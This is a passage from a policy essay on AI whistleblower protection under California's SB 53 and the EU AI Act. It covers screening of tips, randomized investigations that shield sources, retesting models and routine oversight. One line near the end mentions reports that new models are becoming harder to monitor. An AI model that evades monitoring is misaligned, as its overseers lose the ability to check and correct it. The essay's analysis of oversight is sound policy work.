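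The result is relevant because the AI laws in California and the EU use belief-based standards. It supports the worry that an employee who expects to lose her job might send a weak tip to gain whistleblower protection. But laboratory participants risk only small sums and don't have to face their colleagues afterwards. A real engineer who invents a violation also has to give a model, version and date that match the developer's records.

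Fact-based protection would have a serious drawback in AI. If officials could prove only half of the violations that insiders correctly report, the other half of those insiders would lose their protection despite telling the truth. An engineer who knew this might stay silent even if she was certain about what she had seen. A regulator could reduce false reports with less harm to honest insiders by screening tips well and keeping the reasonable-cause standard.

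### Investigating without exposing the source

If officials visit a developer the week after an engineer complained to her manager, the manager will probably guess why they came. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem with a wrongdoer who can't see whether the whistleblower has complained to the authority, but can see whether the authority intervenes and can threaten to retaliate if it does.

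If the authority intervenes after every complaint and at no other time, the manager's threat to retaliate is very effective. He has to carry it out only if the engineer reports him, so he doesn't have to do anything if she stays silent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an authority that responds too predictably to complaints will stop receiving them. It should sometimes intervene without a complaint and sometimes not intervene after one. An intervention then reveals less about who complained, and a manager who punishes his staff after every intervention will often punish people who said nothing.

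The earlier figures show how unpredictable investigations might have to be to hide the existence of a tip. Suppose the regulator investigates 80% of the assessments that lead to a tip and 10% of the rest. Out of 100 deficient assessments, 30 lead to a tip, and the regulator investigates 24 of those. It also investigates seven of the 70 without a tip. A manager who is investigated and knows that his test was weak can therefore work out that the chance there was a tip is 24 in 31, or 77%. A manager whose test was sound would put the chance at only 14%, but he has less reason to retaliate.

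If the regulator instead checks half of the assessments that nobody reported, the guilty manager's estimate of the chance that there was a tip falls to 41%, not much higher than the 30% he would have assumed before the investigation began. Checking so many assessments would be impossible in most industries, but only a few companies train frontier models. It also seems better to add routine checks than to ignore tips at random, since an ignored tip might concern a model that can help someone build a weapon.

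Officials could also hide that a tip prompted their questions by asking for the settings of every biology test a developer has run since the spring, or by sending the same request to several developers. The AI Office already sends requests to many companies at once. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A question prompted by a tip would be hard to notice in a round like that.

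But such precautions take time, and the engineer's model goes on sale in four weeks. Officials could ask her through the AI Office's inbox how many people know the detail they want to use and whether she would accept the risk of a faster, more obvious request. If the case later depends on her testimony, the company will probably learn who she is, because it can contest the evidence against it. She is safer if her tip leads officials to records that can prove the violation without her.

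### Why AI tips are hard to settle

In 80% of Beri and Baker's cases, the wrongdoing was ongoing, so an investigator might have been able to observe it. But a biology test may be over in days, and officials then depend on what the developer kept. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to keep the raw logs. Its five-year retention rule covers only information that the developer redacted from its published documents. An early order to preserve the logs would help, but it would also warn the developer.

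A regulator can sometimes rerun the test. Suppose the customer version scored 22% on the troubleshooting questions and the developer's threshold was 50%. If the AI Office obtained the helpful-only version and it scored 61%, the weak test would have hidden a score above the threshold. If it scored 46%, the developer could reply that the choice of version made no difference to its decision. SB 53 gives neither California office a similar right to test a model, although the Attorney General can subpoena records.

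Even a clear result from a retest can be misleading if it comes months after the original test. Testing tools and methods improve quickly, so a higher score might reflect those improvements rather than a flaw in the original test. To judge whether the developer did enough at the time, officials would have to use the methods available then, and experts might disagree about which ones a competent team would have chosen.

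Finding another witness may be equally hard. If three engineers knew about the wrong version, one is the source, another may have left the company, and the third may be loyal to the manager. Questioning the third could reveal the investigation, so it may be better to start with the former employee.

Tips about plain facts, such as how many days evaluators had access to the model, are the most likely to lead to a finding. A tip that the company "didn't try hard enough" could matter just as much for public safety, but the AI Office might need its outside experts to judge it, and California would have to find its own experts.

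### What routine oversight adds

Routine checks make tips easier to use. If a regulator already holds a developer's test plans, an official can compare them with a tip on the day it arrives, without alerting the company. Tips also make routine checks more efficient. An auditor with hundreds of test runs to review can start with the one from the date the whistleblower gave.

Random checks would also let a regulator estimate the share of assessments that are deficient, which tips alone can't do. The 5% in the example is a guess. If a regulator checked 40 assessments at random and found two deficient ones, its best estimate would be 5%, although the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. With that estimate, the regulator could start to judge whether a year with few tips meant that testing was good or that staff were afraid to report problems.

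For now, both governments rely heavily on what developers tell them. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) complains that the EU's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also want it to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal of a model from the market. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

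California may go further. The state report that the Governor released in November recommends independent testing and letting the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. The Governor has also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws: the one on certifying independent evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

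Outside testing would make the engineer's tip easier to prove, because officials could compare the testers' records with the developer's. But if the testers unknowingly received the customer version, the developer would have an independent report in its favor, and a busy official might trust that report over an anonymous message. Officials could guard against this by asking the testers how they confirmed which version they had.
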